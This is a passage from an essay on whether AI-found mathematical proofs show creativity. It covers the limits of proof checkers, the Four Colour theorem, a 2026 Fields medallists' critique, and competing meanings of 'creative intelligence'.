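A checker does not test novelty, however. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had actually found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list hadn't known about. The proofs were correct, and finding them was useful, but they were other people's. The AlphaProof Nexus results differ because the problems had been open for decades. Novelty is easier to settle in mathematics than in painting, because a theorem either has an earlier proof or it doesn't, and anyone who finds one can point to it.

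The checker also does not measure everything that mathematicians value. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to work through nearly two thousand cases. The proof settled the theorem, but many mathematicians were disappointed because it gave them little sense of why the theorem was true.

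In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a similar complaint about the new proofs. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They also argued that companies harm the field by racing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. Their complaint is about the purpose of mathematics, so it doesn't imply that the machines are uncreative. It does suggest that a correct proof is a useful indicator of understanding, as a high rating is of artistic value, until people begin to aim for the indicator itself. The proof is the better indicator, since everyone at least agrees on whether it is correct.

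The disputes over process and agency have changed little. Plus Maths asks whether AI solved the problems on its own, the same question raised by Allen's picture. Erdős chose the nine questions, generations of mathematicians developed the methods in the training data, and Google's engineers decided how the agents would search. Someone who holds the process view will want to know whether a system found a proof through an unexpected idea or by trying standard techniques one after another, but the checker accepts proofs found either way.

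Defenders of the agency condition have even less reason to concede. Thomson-Jones already grants that generative AI produces genuinely new things, and that it can seem creative to an unprecedented degree, partly because it also appears to have agency. She objects that making things by rules is creative only when an agent does it, and a formal proof follows rules more strictly than any sonnet. She was writing about art, but a verified proof would not oblige her to change her mind, because it removes doubt about whether the work is good, and she did not doubt that.

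### What people mean by "creative intelligence"

People who argue about these results often use the phrase "creative intelligence", or the two words close together, for quite different things.

In the most modest sense, a machine is creative if it does well at tasks that people need creativity for. Arielli and Manovich list this separately from novelty and autonomy, as producing something that ranks higher than human work. Ratings and contest results are direct evidence of it, and the 2026 proofs are even better evidence. Noll's program also met this standard, at least with 59 people out of 100. Elgammal and colleagues wrote that human-level creative work is fundamental to showing that algorithms are intelligent. Their experiments measured creativity in this modest sense, but "intelligent" suggests much more.

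Psychologists use "creative intelligence" for a trait that varies among people. In Robert Sternberg's 1985 theory, it is the ability to cope with new situations, alongside analytical and practical intelligence. To find it in a machine, a researcher would have to set widely varied problems, including kinds the machine hasn't met. Riedl's test does some of this, as do proofs of many unrelated theorems, but one admired painting is little evidence of the trait. Psychologists have reasons to treat a person's score on a test like Torrance's as evidence of the trait, but those reasons don't automatically apply to a machine.

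Lovelace's objection is about origination, whether the ideas come from the machine or from the people who built or instructed it. For someone with this concern, who contributed what matters more than how good the work is. A mediocre story that a machine wrote without human steering could be better evidence of its creativity than *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which took 624 rounds of prompting.

Gaut, Brainard and Thomson-Jones think creativity depends on a mind behind the work, with its own purposes, understanding or curiosity. No output shows this directly, however good it is or how strictly it has been checked, because a system without a mind could produce the same proof or picture. People who use "creative intelligence" in this sense and people who use it to mean strong performance can therefore agree on every fact about the same nine solved problems and still give opposite answers.
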